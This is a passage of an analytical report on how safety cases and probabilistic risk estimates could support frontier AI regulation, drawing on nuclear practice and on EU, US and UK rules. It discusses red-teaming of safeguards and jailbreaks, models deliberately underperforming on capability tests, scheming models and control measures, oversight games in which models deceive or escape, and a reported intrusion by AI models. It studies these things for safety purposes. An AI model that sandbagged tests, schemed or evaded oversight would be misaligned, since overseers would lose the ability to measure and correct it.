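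One operator used the two methods together when its plant was nearing the end of its life and a change in how the plant ran put more demand on the cranes that handle fuel. The PRA showed that some of the cranes posed a relatively high risk. The operator compared that risk with the time and cost of improvements and decided that it was not ALARP. It had to modify the cranes before it could argue that the risk was ALARP.

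ONR is revising its principles to make the role of the numbers clearer. It has renamed the "numerical targets" as "risk indicators" and the lower level, formerly an "objective", as a "regulatory focus level" (ONR, 2026). In the draft, ONR tells inspectors not to treat the lower level as a target, and to leave risks below it alone only if the estimate is credible (*Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, 2026). The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR expected to publish the revised principles in December 2026 (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

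For the worst accidents, the draft calls for strong evidence of both kinds. Operators should show that a large or early release of radioactive material is either physically impossible or extremely unlikely "with a high degree of confidence". To show that it is extremely unlikely, they need a very low estimated frequency. However low that estimate is, they also need suitable safety measures at several levels, from preventing faults to controlling a severe accident.

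### Why American regulators say "risk-informed"

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came to a similar position after its trouble with the Reactor Safety Study. The NRC regards NUREG-1150, a later five-plant study that used improved methods, as a significant turning point in its use of risk assessment. In 1999 it published the *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* to define its terms. The NRC's *Commission Publishes 'White Paper' Report on Risk-Informed, Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) explains that the agency wanted its staff, the industry and the public to understand these terms in the same way.

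Under *risk-based* regulation, the calculated risk would settle the decision. *Strategy Needed to Develop A Risk-Informed Safety Approach*, testimony to a congressional subcommittee, describes *risk-informed* regulation, in which officials consider the calculated risk together with engineering analyses and operating experience. This protects against errors in the calculation. If a rule requires a second cooling system, the plant has one even if the analyst has underestimated how often the first will fail.

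The protection is weaker if the regulator uses the estimates to relax the rules. The testimony also reports that the NRC expected the new approach to reduce unnecessary costs to the industry without reducing safety. One danger, which ONR warns its inspectors about, is "salami-slicing", where an operator justifies many small cuts to maintenance one at a time without considering their combined effect.

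### From a red-team test to a safety claim

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) combines the two methods for a hypothetical AI assistant. Without safeguards, the assistant could help people cause large-scale harm, so the developer cannot make an inability argument. The top-level claim is instead that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. The case focuses on novices, who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

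Red-teamers try to get the assistant to answer a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each answer takes them. By itself this result is hard to use, because nobody knows how many hours of delay are enough. The developer therefore enters it into an *uplift model*, which estimates the annual harm as

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ is the damage from a successful one, $p(t)$ is the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$, and $f(t)$ describes how long novices are willing to spend. The uplift is $R$ with the safeguarded assistant minus $R$ without any assistant.

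Safeguards reduce the risk in this model only by causing delay. If a novice makes $Q$ requests per week and needs $E(r)$ extra weeks to get $r$ of them past the safeguards, then

$$p_{\text{with safeguards}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{without safeguards}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

The novice has the same chance of success as before, but only after more work, and many will have given up by then.

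The paper's text gives no parameter values, so the figures below are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, they assume a novice has a 5 percent chance of success after 40 answered requests and no chance before that.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time to get one request past the safeguards | 10 hours | Measured by red-teaming, then extrapolated |
| Extra time per request because of account bans | 5 hours | Measured separately, with expert adjustment for illegal methods |
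| Requests a novice makes without safeguards | 4 per week, so 10 weeks for 40 | Judged, using capability tests |
| Time needed with safeguards | 10 weeks + 600 hours = 25 weeks | Calculated, at 40 hours a week |
| Novices who would persist for 25 weeks | 4% | Judged |
| Attempts per year | 20 | Judged |
| Chance of success after 40 requests | 5% | Judged, using capability tests |
| Deaths per success | 100 | Judged |
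| Expected deaths per year with the assistant | 20 × 0.04 × 0.05 × 100 = 4 | Calculated |

Suppose the same work would take 50 weeks without any assistant, and 1 percent of novices would persist that long. The expected number of deaths would then be one a year, so the assistant adds three. If the limit is five, the developer can claim that the risk is acceptable.

The original measurement of 10 hours per request affects this result only through judgements about how novices behave. If 8 percent of them, rather than 4 percent, would persist for 25 weeks, the assistant would add seven deaths a year and fail, even though the red-teamers' results would be the same. Describing the final figure as a measurement of the safeguards would therefore be misleading.

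The rest of the safety case is meant to show that the inputs are cautious. Some of its evidence is easy to check. For example, the developer hires red-teamers for their skill at evading safeguards, pays them large sums for succeeding and makes sure they own no shares in the company. But "expert assessment" is the only evidence that the test requests are representative, or that the uplift model's assumptions and parameters are cautious.

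Clymer and colleagues also allow for safeguards that fail after release. In their example simulation, somebody finds a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard, and the risk exceeds the limit three months later. The developer promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month, an arbitrary placeholder for the time a real developer would need. The three months depend on the example's parameters and on an assumption that the jailbreak would not attract more attempts, which seems doubtful if somebody posts it online. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to deal with harms that take only days, and they call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

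### What each method adds to the other

Numerical estimates make it easier to challenge vague words such as "low". *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates how likely a lone attacker is to cause an epidemic in a given year. If AI enabled another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks, the annual probability might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. That increase is nearly sevenfold and equivalent to 12,000 more expected deaths a year, yet both probabilities could be called "low". Anthropic's August estimate divided risk into factors but rated them in words, so readers could not do a calculation like this.

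Arguments, in turn, make numbers easier to challenge. Dividing 12,000 deaths by the 0.85 percentage point increase gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A reader who sees only the 12,000 total could easily miss how much it depends on the 1.4 million figure. In a safety case, that figure would be a claim with its own evidence, and a reviewer could raise a defeater against it. Buhl and colleagues expect explicit arguments to help developers and outsiders find shortcomings in risk assessments.

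Feakins and colleagues want systematic risk assessment to underpin every safety case, because otherwise the case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its authors already believed. Trying to estimate how often a safeguard fails may show an analyst that nobody knows, a gap that can go unnoticed when a purely verbal case just describes the safeguard as "robust".

### When both methods use the same inputs

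Comparing a safety case with a risk estimate will not reveal errors in evidence that both depend on. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an estimate is far too low, and reviewers of the safety case would catch nine in ten such errors. The chance of an undetected error is then 1 percent. But if half of the errors come from a capability test that the reviewers also trust, they will miss that half, and the chance rises to 5.5 percent.

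The misuse safety case is exposed to this problem in several places. Capability tests help estimate the novice's chance of success and also support the claim that no other route to harm matters. An AI model that deliberately underperformed on these tests could therefore both lower the estimate and hide other routes. Experts choose the uplift model's parameters and judge whether they are cautious, but the case does not require different experts for the two tasks. If the experts overlook a route or a type of attacker, it will be missing from both the calculation and the argument.

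British nuclear practice has some protection against shared errors. Design basis analysis does not depend on an accurate failure rate for each safeguard, so much of it still holds if those rates are wrong. An AI developer could similarly set a rule, for example that no single jailbreak may defeat every safeguard, and test it without estimating the number of attackers. The misuse case has no such rule, and its conclusion depends on the uplift model. Misuse is also unusually hard to quantify. ONR notes that nuclear analysts do not usually apply PRA to sabotage or terrorism, and that the use of PRA in security assessments is still a research topic.

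It also helps if someone else can rerun the calculation with different inputs. ONR keeps copies of the risk models for all of Britain's operating civil reactors and changes them to reflect reported incidents. After one plant had several failures of its grid supply, ONR raised the frequency of grid failures in the model and found that the increase in risk had high safety significance. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* links to an interactive version of the uplift model, so a sceptic can enter a different estimate of how long attackers persist. But there are few recorded attacks to base that estimate on, and the red-team results would still come from the developer's own evaluation.

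Combining the methods cannot make up for missing knowledge. ONR accepts that a PRA may be meaningless for an old waste store if nobody knows what is in it, and suggests a worst-case calculation instead. For the invented assistant, the worst case is that the safeguards cause no delay. If 30 percent of novices would persist for the 10 weeks they would then need, the assistant would add 29 expected deaths a year, far above the limit of five. That calculation does not rely on the red-team results, but it would rule out releasing the assistant however good its safeguards were. Clymer and colleagues worry that assessments this cautious would "cry wolf" and burden developers unnecessarily. A developer who wants the assessment to count the safeguards has to use the uncertain estimates of how attackers behave.

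## What do regulators ask for, and who decides what risk is acceptable?

In the misuse example, the developer could release the assistant only if it added no more than five expected deaths a year. Somebody had to choose that limit, because neither the uplift model nor the safety case produced it. British nuclear inspectors publish the risk levels they work with, but the main rules now in force for frontier AI leave that choice largely to the developer.

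### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union comes closest to requiring both methods. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and the Code of Practice sets out one way to fulfil them. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies may show compliance by other means. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. It covers the models but not the products that other companies build on them, which is awkward for anyone writing a safety case, because a safety case normally concerns one use in one setting.

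Providers that sign the Code estimate a model's risks and compare them with acceptance criteria. Under Commitment 4, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they use the result to decide whether to keep developing, selling or using the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance and in measurable terms based on what the model can do. A provider therefore can't quietly relax its criteria just before a release. The rule gives less protection against a provider that rewrites its criteria between models, as Anthropic did with its threshold for new biological weapons.

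The provider also has to justify its decision in a report on the model. OpenAI, for example, wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both the Code and Californian law. Under the framework, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control, though it is still working out how to assess manipulation. It then records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. The estimates are a form of probabilistic risk assessment, and the written justification is a simple safety case.

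OpenAI counts a harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Its criteria for accepting risk use capability tiers and do not set a maximum probability of such harm. The top cyber tier includes models that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. According to the AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra can do this, and OpenAI released it with tighter safeguards, so reaching the top tier does not rule out release. The decision depends on whether OpenAI thinks its safeguards are sufficient, and outsiders have no figure to check that judgment against.

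The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order corrective measures, according to a Chinese news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three percent of a year's turnover is about eleven days' sales, so a company that expected to lose more than that by delaying a release might prefer to risk the fine. Losing access to the European market would be a much stronger deterrent.

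The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). But a provider can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to accept its reasoning, whereas a North Sea operator needs the regulator to accept its safety case before it can operate.

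### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, describes companies designing their own risk management and disclosing the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later policy, which could entrench bad rules if made too early or leave people unprotected if made too late.

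New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| Jurisdiction | What developers must provide | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A risk estimate and a reasoned justification, if they follow the Code | The AI Office, with powers to inspect, restrict and fine |
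| California, New York and Illinois | Mainly disclosure: a published safety framework and incident reports | State authorities |
| United Kingdom | Nothing specific to frontier AI | The AI Security Institute, if the developer cooperates |

Disclosure lets officials check whether a company does what it promised, but a company could publish an undemanding framework and follow it. To find out whether the framework keeps the risk low, officials would still need an argument or an estimate, and someone able to judge it.

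The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good reason not to write detailed technical rules into law, but a weaker objection to safety cases, because the developer chooses the method and must show that it works.

### The gaps that British MPs identified

On 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, a report on AI safety and the first from a longer inquiry. Britain has no legislation specifically for frontier AI, and its AI Security Institute is not a regulator. The report lists ten gaps that result. The first is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Several others limit what the government can find out. It has no statutory power to obtain access to models. There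 is also no independent verification of developers' safety claims, no requirement for safety evidence before release and no mandatory incident reporting, and whistleblowers have too little protection.

The committee also found insufficient controls on training and internal use, no power to halt a deployment, weak safeguards for irreversible releases, and inadequate liability when something goes wrong. The current voluntary arrangements don't guarantee that anyone will act if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees.

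The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to publish a strategy explaining how existing and new laws will work together. It suggests that five approaches may be needed:

- targeted legislation for known risks
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

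A duty to prevent harm would resemble the goal-setting rules in British factory law, and it would need a similar qualification, because no developer can prevent all harm. Parliament could borrow the ALARP test, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", but it would still have to decide what happens when the remaining risk is too high for any benefit to justify.

The EU already has versions of several powers the committee found missing, including the power to access and restrict models. The first gap exists there too, because providers set their own acceptance criteria.

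On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that four principles should guide a new conversation about AI: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and AI as a force for good (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The principles are a starting point for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. They are not law and do not set an acceptable level of risk.

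### From a risk limit to a test score

A *risk threshold* is a level of risk above which a developer may not deploy a system or develop it further. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Twenty-seven countries and the EU announced there that they intended to do the same, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). Britain co-hosted the summit, but two and a half years later its MPs still listed the lack of thresholds as a gap.

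Instead of risk thresholds, developers and governments more often use compute thresholds or capability thresholds. A *compute threshold* is based on how much computation went into a model, and a *capability threshold* on what the model can do. Compute and capabilities are easier to measure than risk, but neither shows how much harm is likely. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler and others, 2024) proposes using risk thresholds to decide where to set capability thresholds. Developers would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a particular model.

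An invented example shows how this might work. Let $L$ be the highest acceptable number of successful attacks per year, $N$ the number of attempts per year, and $s(c)$ the chance that an attempt succeeds when the attacker has an AI that scores $c$ on a test. The developer needs

$$N \times s(c) \le L$$

If the limit is one successful attack in 1,000 years and 20 people try each year, each attempt may have at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of success. The capability threshold is the test score at which the AI would raise an attacker's chances to that level. If 60 people try each year, the permitted chance falls to 1 in 60,000 and the threshold must be lower. The function $s$, which converts a test score into a chance of success, is even more uncertain than $N$, the number of attempts each year, because nobody has good data connecting test scores with successful attacks.

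Raman and colleagues accept that for rare or unprecedented catastrophes, this sort of estimate may give a very broad range rather than a clear threshold. They recommend a margin of safety, which in the example would mean assuming 60 attempts or more. They would rather have "good, not perfect" thresholds now than wait for better data. OpenAI applies a similar margin when it treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it cannot rule out that the model has done so.

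Regulators would find a capability threshold easier to enforce than a risk threshold. An inspector with access to the model can repeat the test and check whether the score is below the capability threshold, provided that the model is not deliberately underperforming. But by the 3/n rule, it would take about 3,000 years without a successful attack to show from the record alone that the risk is below one in 1,000 years. To conclude that the risk was acceptable, the inspector therefore has to rely on the developer's risk model or build another.

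### The same estimate, three verdicts

Even a perfect risk estimate would not be enough to decide whether to release a model. Consider an example with invented figures, in which five companies have similar models that together create a 3 in 10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that would kill a million people. If one company withdrew its model, most attackers would use another, so the chance would fall by only 0.2 in 10,000. The five models together also save 1,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research, and the highest acceptable risk is 1 in 10,000 per year.

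| Standard | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk | 3 in 10,000 is above the limit | Unacceptable |
| Risk added by one company | 1 in 50,000 is below the limit | Acceptable |
| Risks against benefits | 300 expected deaths against 1,000 lives saved | Acceptable |

The verdicts differ because the standards differ, not because anyone has made an arithmetical mistake. Neither a safety case nor a probabilistic risk assessment can show which standard is right.

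The second standard looks reasonable to each company, but all five can use it to justify releasing their models, which leaves the total risk at three times the limit. A regulator with authority over all five could prevent this by applying the absolute standard to each of them, but one with authority over only a single company might remove very little risk and send that company's users to the other four.

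A company that counts only the risk it adds should also count only the benefits it adds. If the other four models could do nearly all the same medical research, the fifth would save few additional lives. Comparing the 20 expected deaths one company adds with the 1,000 lives all five models save would make its model look far better than it is.

The third standard treats a life saved by research as equal to a life lost in a catastrophe. Some people would reject this because the victims might never have used AI or agreed to the risk. Others would give extra weight to a disaster from which society might not recover. Delay also harms patients who might have had a treatment sooner. More testing could improve the estimates of 300 and 1,000, but someone would still have to decide how to compare them.

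The choice of baseline matters too. OpenAI compares how much a model helps novices create known biological or chemical threats with how much the tools available in 2021 would help them. A fixed baseline prevents each new model from looking harmless just because the last one was nearly as dangerous. Someone who wanted to know only how much the newest release adds would choose a later year.

Technical decisions can also hide value judgements. Raman and colleagues note that capability tests can build in a tolerance for risk without stating it. A developer who sets the pass mark at the level of an expert instead of a novice has accepted more risk. There is also disagreement about which harms count. Raman and colleagues include discrimination and socioeconomic disruption among potentially intolerable risks, while the companies' frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI.

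The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concludes that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. This seems right for risks that fall on people who are not the developer's customers. But ministers would have to decide while experts disagree about facts as well as values. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

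### Who can review a safety case?

A regulator that sets a limit also needs people who can tell whether a developer has met it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the EU's enforcement powers began. If companies released 18 covered models a year (an invented figure) and the unit did nothing else, it could spend two person-years on each. Anthropic needed six months to produce its pilot sabotage report. By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Ziosi and colleagues think California will also have to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

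Reviewers need access as well as expertise. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. In the exchange with the prime minister, Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's publication about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A developer may have good security reasons for a redaction. But if it controls both the evidence and what the reviewer may publish, readers have to trust both the evidence it provides and its reasons for redacting. A regulator with a legal right to the evidence could at least check whether the redactions were justified.

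Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies. They would see far more than someone reading a finished report, but they might come to share the assumptions of the people they worked with. The pool of experts is small, and people in it move between organisations. Of the 13 people who wrote *Trust but Verify*, one now works for Anthropic and another for the California Office of Emergency Services, and one of its five advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge and don't show that anyone's judgement was biased, but they make it harder to find reviewers with no past or likely future connection to the companies they assess.

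Private firms could provide some of the missing capacity. According to the government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, Britain had more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in 2024, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy. The count covers assurance for all kinds of AI, so it does not establish how many firms could assess a frontier model. A firm that developers choose and pay also has a reason to avoid being stricter than its competitors. A regulator could reduce that pressure by assigning reviewers itself and charging developers for the work.

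Developers also need their own reviewers. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines four responsibilities that the Code requires providers to allocate: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Separating assurance from ownership means that the person responsible for a risk is not the only one vouching that it is under control. This should catch some mistakes, although all internal reviewers still depend on the company for their salaries.

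### What would mandatory safety cases cost?

*Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026), a critique of British regulation in general, distinguishes the cost of doing what a rule requires from the cost of demonstrating that it has been done. For a safety case, the cost of doing what is required includes new safeguards and delayed releases, while the cost of demonstrating it includes writing and reviewing the argument. The paper cites survey figures showing that the smallest firms spend about 18 times as much time per employee on complying with regulation as medium-sized firms do. A requirement limited to the most capable models would spare most small companies, though it might still discourage a new competitor from training such a model.

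The offshore oil industry committed more than £1 billion to its safety case regulations, but its platforms stayed in service for decades, while a frontier AI developer might have to rewrite much of its case every few months. If the same specialists write the case and build the safeguards, time spent on one delays the other.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the work reduces risk. Suppose a safety case costs £50 million, including the cost of delay, and a catastrophe would cost £1 trillion (invented figures). The safety case pays for itself if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 20,000. That is a small reduction, but nobody has measured how much safety cases reduce the probability of an accident. The reduction probably also depends on whether the reviewer can block release, because a developer that can release its model regardless of the findings has less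 reason to act on them.

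## Is either method enough to justify a high-stakes deployment?

Requiring safety cases is worthwhile only if developers can make convincing ones for the systems that could do the most harm. Researchers disagree about whether they can. Some want developers to calculate the probability of disaster and keep it below a limit. Others would allow deployment only if the developer has made a convincing safety case. Critics of both ideas expect neither to work in time and want developers to report the dangers they find. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that both methods miss a common way accidents happen.

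### Calculate the risk and keep it below a limit

Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Arthur Compton, who helped lead the project, said in 1959 that he had approved the test after calculating the odds at slightly less than one in three million, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI safety, wants AI companies to make a similar calculation before releasing *superintelligence*, AI that surpasses human intelligence in every respect. They would calculate the probability that it escapes human control, which Tegmark and his colleagues call the *Compton constant*.

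In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) took a first step towards calculating how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a much stronger model. They had language models play four games in which one model tries to deceive or escape and another tries to stop it. They then estimated the overseer's success rate against a model whose lead, in chess, would mean scoring about ten points out of eleven. The estimated rate was 9 to 14 percent in three of the games and 52 percent in the fourth, a debate in which a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

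Tegmark told The Guardian that he put the probability of highly advanced AI posing an existential threat at 90 percent, which is close to the failure rates in the first three games. But those rates are not yet estimates of the Compton constant, because the models were instructed to play roles in simplified games. Engels and colleagues leave more realistic tests to future work.

Anyone who calculates the probability also needs a limit to compare it with. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has put his at 2 percent, meaning that he would not halt AI development over a smaller chance of extinction. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying such a limit to each release separately, because the risks accumulate. If each release has a probability $p$ of ending in disaster, and releases come at intervals of $\tau$, the chance of having avoided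 disaster until time $t$ is

$$P(t) = (1-p)^{t/\tau}$$

If each release has an independent 2 percent risk of failure and there is one release a month, the chance of having no failures falls below half within three years. To keep the total risk of 100 releases below 2 percent, the risk of each release would have to stay below about 1 in 5,000.

The story of the nuclear test also shows that such numbers can be unreliable and can leave out the physicists' doubts about their own argument. Engels and colleagues give Compton's figure as 3 in 100,000, about 90 times the odds in The Guardian, and call the story apocryphal. The physicists' written analysis, dated 1946, found ignition very unlikely, but Häggström points out that its last sentence described the argument as complex and short of experimental support, which made "further work on the subject highly desirable".

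In 2024, David Dalrymple and others proposed replacing the estimate with a proof. Their approach has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification or puts an upper bound on the probability that it won't. Outsiders could check the proof without trusting the AI or its developer.

But the proof covers only what the model of the world describes, so most of the remaining risk would probably come from what the model omits. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind such proofs, to be hard to apply to general-purpose neural networks, because engineers have long doubted that these methods are practical even for much simpler software. Even if proofs became easy to produce, someone would still have to show that the model of the world was accurate enough, including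 in how it describes human behavior.

### Can anyone justify a probability of catastrophe?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can derive a probability from similar past events, a theory or personal judgement. They argue that no past event is similar enough, and that there is no theory comparable to the physics of asteroid impacts, which lets scientists extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones.

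That leaves judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more. The participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't settle whose estimate of a rare risk is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better one would come out ahead. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare risks for an entire career without anyone detecting it from the scores.

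A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that uncertainty also applies to the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast. They answer that anyone who wants the state to restrict people's freedom has to justify the probability behind the restriction. Häggström agrees that no reliable probabilities exist, but puts the burden of proof on developers and wants them to show that the risk is small, because they are exposing everyone else to it.

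Their argument is weaker against estimates of narrower risks:

| Risk | Similar past events | Theory connecting cause and harm | Could events test the estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware losses when criminals use AI | Many, but poorly recorded | Known stages of an attack, but little data connecting AI test scores to losses | Yes, within a few years |
| An epidemic started by someone with AI help | Very few | Some of the steps | Only some of the steps |
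| Losing control of a superintelligent AI | None | None that experts agree on | No |

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build a track record by making many of them. Rough estimates of ransomware losses may be wrong by a factor of 100, but better records of attacks could in principle reveal the error. Researchers estimating the risk of a deliberate epidemic can test how much AI helps with a laboratory task, but they have to judge how many people would attempt an attack. The objection applies in full to estimates of the risk of losing control of AI.

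### Require a convincing safety case

Buhl and colleagues propose that developers use safety cases to decide whether to deploy a system, and that regulators use them to check compliance with safety requirements. Hilton and others have since developed the idea. A company's safety framework sets policies for the whole organisation, and a safety case would explain how a particular system satisfies them. If deployment requires a convincing safety case, a developer that cannot explain why its system is safe enough would not be allowed to deploy it.

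Requiring compelling evidence of safety before a developer may proceed is most useful when evidence is scarce and the developer controls most of it. A developer that doesn't look very hard for evidence would have to stop under this rule, but could keep going if it only had to stop when there was compelling evidence of danger.

The rule's effect depends on what reviewers count as convincing. If the standard is vague, politicians can pressure a regulator to accept a weak case. If it is as strict as the one for nuclear reactors, perhaps no developer of a highly capable system could meet it, and the rule would amount to a ban. Supporters could reasonably reply that a system nobody can show to be safe should not be used.

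The success of safety cases in other industries is also limited evidence that they would work against an intelligent opponent. Engineers developed them mainly for machines that fail by accident, but an AI developer also has to worry about attackers and about a model that might work against its overseers. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, despite efforts to combine them.

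### Report the dangers instead

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that AI companies will produce strong safety cases in time. Greenblatt's standard for a strong case is a chance of existential catastrophe below 0.25 percent over a company's lifetime. If companies build AI that outperforms top human experts within four years, Greenblatt gives them less than a 20 percent chance of meeting that standard.

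One reason is security. The company would have to protect such a model from theft by the most capable states. Another is *scheming*, in which a model hides its aims and works against its developers. Even if the evidence were unusually favourable, Greenblatt might still put the chance of scheming at about 3 percent, or 12 times the limit. Controls on the model would have to reduce the risk the rest of the way, and Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 40 percent chance that the company could not achieve even a tenfold reduction at a cost it could bear. These are personal judgements of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. But the argument holds even if only a few percentage points of doubt remain, and it is hard to see what evidence would remove them.

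Joshua Clymer, who led the paper on the four families of safety argument, is more optimistic but also distinguishes fair confidence from high assurance. Clymer did not expect companies to be able to give high assurance against extinction from vastly superhuman AI for at least five years, partly because nobody can build such systems repeatedly and learn from the disasters. But Clymer thought a developer could be more than 90 percent confident that a superintelligent system was safe, and perhaps more than 95 percent after a couple of years of careful research.

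The argument relies on a chain of deference. People check a first AI on tasks similar to those they plan to give it. That AI helps develop a more capable successor and judges whether it is safe, and the process repeats until a successor is superintelligent. If there were ten handovers and all had to succeed, 99 percent confidence in each would give about 90 percent overall. Meeting Greenblatt's limit of 0.25 percent would require about 99.975 percent confidence in each. Someone could therefore accept Clymer's argument and still think that nobody should build the system. Someone else might accept those odds if a less careful company would otherwise build it first.

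In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt proposes that a company instead publish a report of the important evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and risks it cannot rule out. The report would not have to state a level of risk. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would request missing information, add their own notes, and comment on whether redactions hid anything important. Clymer also prefers risk reports in the near term, because safety cases take more work and put a stricter condition on development, which makes it harder to win political support for them.

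Greenblatt agrees with the other camp that developers should bear the burden of proof, and would have them announce when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety. Developers might even include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise. The two camps disagree mostly about what would happen after a bad safety case. Greenblatt expects the company to carry on, because the criticism "that safety case was poorly done" is unlikely to provoke strong action, whereas clear evidence of danger might.

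A risk report does not oblige anyone to stop either. Greenblatt worries about tests that could contribute to a safety case if they went well but would change nobody's actions if they went badly. Reviewers of either kind of document could guard against this by asking the developer, before each important test, what it would do after a bad result.

### Does arguing for safety make people overconfident?

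Greenblatt also thinks that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe would make them worse at judging whether it is. The company would want a case that made it look good, and probably wouldn't stop if the case failed. Leveson similarly criticized safety cases in older industries. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes, first among her criticisms, and finds that her criticisms are similar to the Nimrod inquiry's.

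Bias can ruin a safety case without anyone lying. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model would always pass a certain test, and a dangerous one would pass 20 percent of the time. If the developer chooses the test in advance and the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2 percent. Now suppose the developer runs ten independent tests of this kind and reports one that the model passed. A dangerous model would pass at least one of them 89 percent of the time, so the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to 9 percent. A reader who sees one genuine pass cannot tell which of these happened. (The figures are invented.)

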